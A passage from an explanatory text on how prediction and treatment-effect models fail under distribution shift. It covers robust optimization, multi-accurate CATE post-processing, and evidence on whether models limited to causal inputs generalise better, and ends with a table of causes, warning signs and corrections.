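A developer who does not know where a model will be used can train it for the worst case. Robust optimization chooses the model f that minimises the largest average loss over a set of possible target populations:

min_f max_q Σ q(x) L_f(x)

This can make predictions too cautious. In the example with risks of 10% for young people and 30% for old people, suppose the model must again give everyone the same prediction. Old people's outcomes are harder to predict, so the worst population is entirely old, and the robust choice is to predict 30% for everyone. That is three times the true risk for young people, and it raises the average squared loss in the source from 0.120 to 0.146. If the model can treat the two groups separately, robust training changes nothing. Guo and colleagues tested one such algorithm, GroupDRO, which minimises the error in the worst training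 period, and it gave no clear advantage either.

Kern, Kim and Zhou (2024), in *Multi-Accurate CATE is Robust to Unknown Covariate Shifts*, instead correct a fitted treatment-effect model wherever its errors follow a pattern. The basic version works as follows:

1. Fit one outcome model for treated people and another for untreated people.
2. On separate data, calculate each model's errors and fit a simple model that predicts them from the inputs.
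3. If the errors are predictable, adjust the outcome model and test it again.
4. Stop when no pattern of the chosen kind is larger than a small limit α, then subtract one outcome model from the other to get the CATE.

Suppose the model for treated patients overestimates young patients' risk by 2 points and underestimates old patients' risk by 8. In a source that is 80% young, these errors cancel. In a target that is half young, the model underestimates the average risk by 3 points, and the estimated effect is wrong by the same amount. Step 2 would show that the errors depend on age, and step 3 would remove them before anyone knew the target's makeup.

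The guarantee follows from the weighting formula. Let μ̃ₜ be the adjusted outcome model for treatment t, and let wₜ(x) be the share of people in the target who have inputs x, divided by the share who have inputs x among source people who received t. The model's average error in the target is E[wₜ(X)(Y − μ̃ₜ(X)) | T = t]. If wₜ is one of the patterns that step 2 searches for, this error is at most α. Errors in the two outcome models can then bias the average estimated effect by at most 2α.

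The guarantee requires a covariate shift, no unobserved confounding and a broad enough search. The researchers used ridge regression, a form of linear regression, which covers only weights that are a linear function of the inputs. Nobody can check in advance whether this is broad enough for an unknown target. The guarantee also covers only averages, so errors for individuals can still be large.

In simulations, the adjustment consistently made the basic estimator more accurate under moderate and strong shifts. When training data were scarce, it also beat causal forests, a leading method for estimating CATEs. The gains shrank as the training data grew. Kern and colleagues also used a small trial from the Women's Health Initiative to adjust its observational study's estimates of how hormone therapy affects blood pressure. The adjustment reduced both bias and squared error. However, the researchers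 had to estimate the "true" individual effects from other trial participants, so the measured errors are uncertain.

### Do models with only causal inputs travel better?

In theory, a model that uses only the direct causes of an outcome should keep working under many distribution shifts. If the process that produces the outcome is the same everywhere, P(Y | direct causes) stays the same even when the causes become more or less common. The relationship between the outcome and its consequences, such as symptoms, may still change. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of skin cancer, where a symptom may look different in a population with another skin tone.

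*Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) compared models on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. In every task, models with all available inputs were more accurate than models with only causal inputs, both in the original setting and in new ones. Using only causal inputs did not reduce the drop in accuracy between settings either. Algorithms designed to exploit causal structure did no better than ordinary models trained on the causal inputs.

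For instance, in the frailty example, confusion does not cause death but gives some information about frailty. Using it as an input raises the predicted average risk from 20% to 23%, slightly closer to the true 40%.

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies that the outcome's dependence on several of the "causal" inputs changed between settings, and that some non-causal inputs were stable. On this view, the experiments show that the theory's assumptions failed, so the theory itself remains untested. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen et al., 2024) argues that a dataset can test such methods only if misleading correlations reverse or become much weaker in the new setting.

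These objections support the theory more than its use in practice. A hospital or employment office rarely knows which of its inputs are stable, and if the recorded causes omit something like frailty, the theory does not apply. Nastl and Hardt therefore give good reason not to discard non-causal inputs by default. Removing one is easier to justify when developers know that its meaning will change, as with a test that the new hospital orders for everyone.

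Causal knowledge may be more useful alongside a few target outcomes. Kostin and colleagues consider a developer who has several candidate sets of stable inputs, trains a model on each in the source, and uses target outcomes to choose among them. For linear regression, the number of outcomes needed is roughly proportional to

log(number of candidates) / Δ

where Δ is the gap in target error between the best candidate and the others. Halving the gap doubles the number of outcomes needed. With fewer, no algorithm can reliably benefit from the candidates. Large shifts tend to create large gaps, so causal knowledge helps most when the settings differ greatly.

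### When correction is not enough

An institution cannot correct some failures with its existing records, for example when the target population includes people unlike any in the source data, or when new outcomes take a year to arrive. If a wrong decision would have serious consequences, the institution should stop using the scores for the affected people until it has new outcomes.

| Cause | Distinguishing sign | Correction | Required data |
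|---|---|---|---|
| Changed measurement or data extraction | The difference disappears when both sites prepare the data in the same way | Repair the data | Details of how each site measures and extracts its inputs |
| Covariate shift to a known target | Inputs change, but risk at given inputs does not | Reweight, or train a more flexible model | Target inputs; target outcomes to confirm the sign |
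| Covariate shift to an unknown target | None before deployment | Multi-accurate post-processing for CATEs; robust optimization, with weak evidence | Source records kept separate from training |
| The outcome becomes more or less common, but cases and non-cases look the same as before | AUROC is steady, but calibration fails | Rescale the odds | Target inputs |
| Other outcome shift | Risk at given inputs changes | Recalibrate if everyone with the same score changed alike; otherwise retrain | Target outcomes, with more needed for retraining |
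| A hidden subgroup becomes more or less common | Looks like outcome shift, and a proxy for the subgroup also changes | Proxy method, or retrain | A valid proxy, plus a concept or several varied sources; otherwise target outcomes |
| Missingness shift | Recording rates change suddenly, but the people do not | Adjust for the new recording rates, or reproduce the gaps in old records | Recording rates in source and target |
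| Unobserved confounding of a CATE | The records disagree with a trial of similar people | Correct the estimates with the trial | A randomised trial |
| Performative feedback | Fewer events than predicted among treated patients, but not among comparable untreated ones | Keep the model, and account for treatment when retraining | Treatment records with all confounders, or randomly hidden scores |
| People unlike any in the source | Weights are enormous or undefined | None; do not use the model for these people | New outcomes from such people |
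| Possible confounding, with no trial | The range of plausible effects includes both benefit and harm | None; do not use the estimates to choose treatment | A new randomised trial |
| Outcome shift with slow outcomes | A known change in care or the economy, with no outcomes yet | None for now; withdraw the model if errors are costly | Outcomes from after the change |
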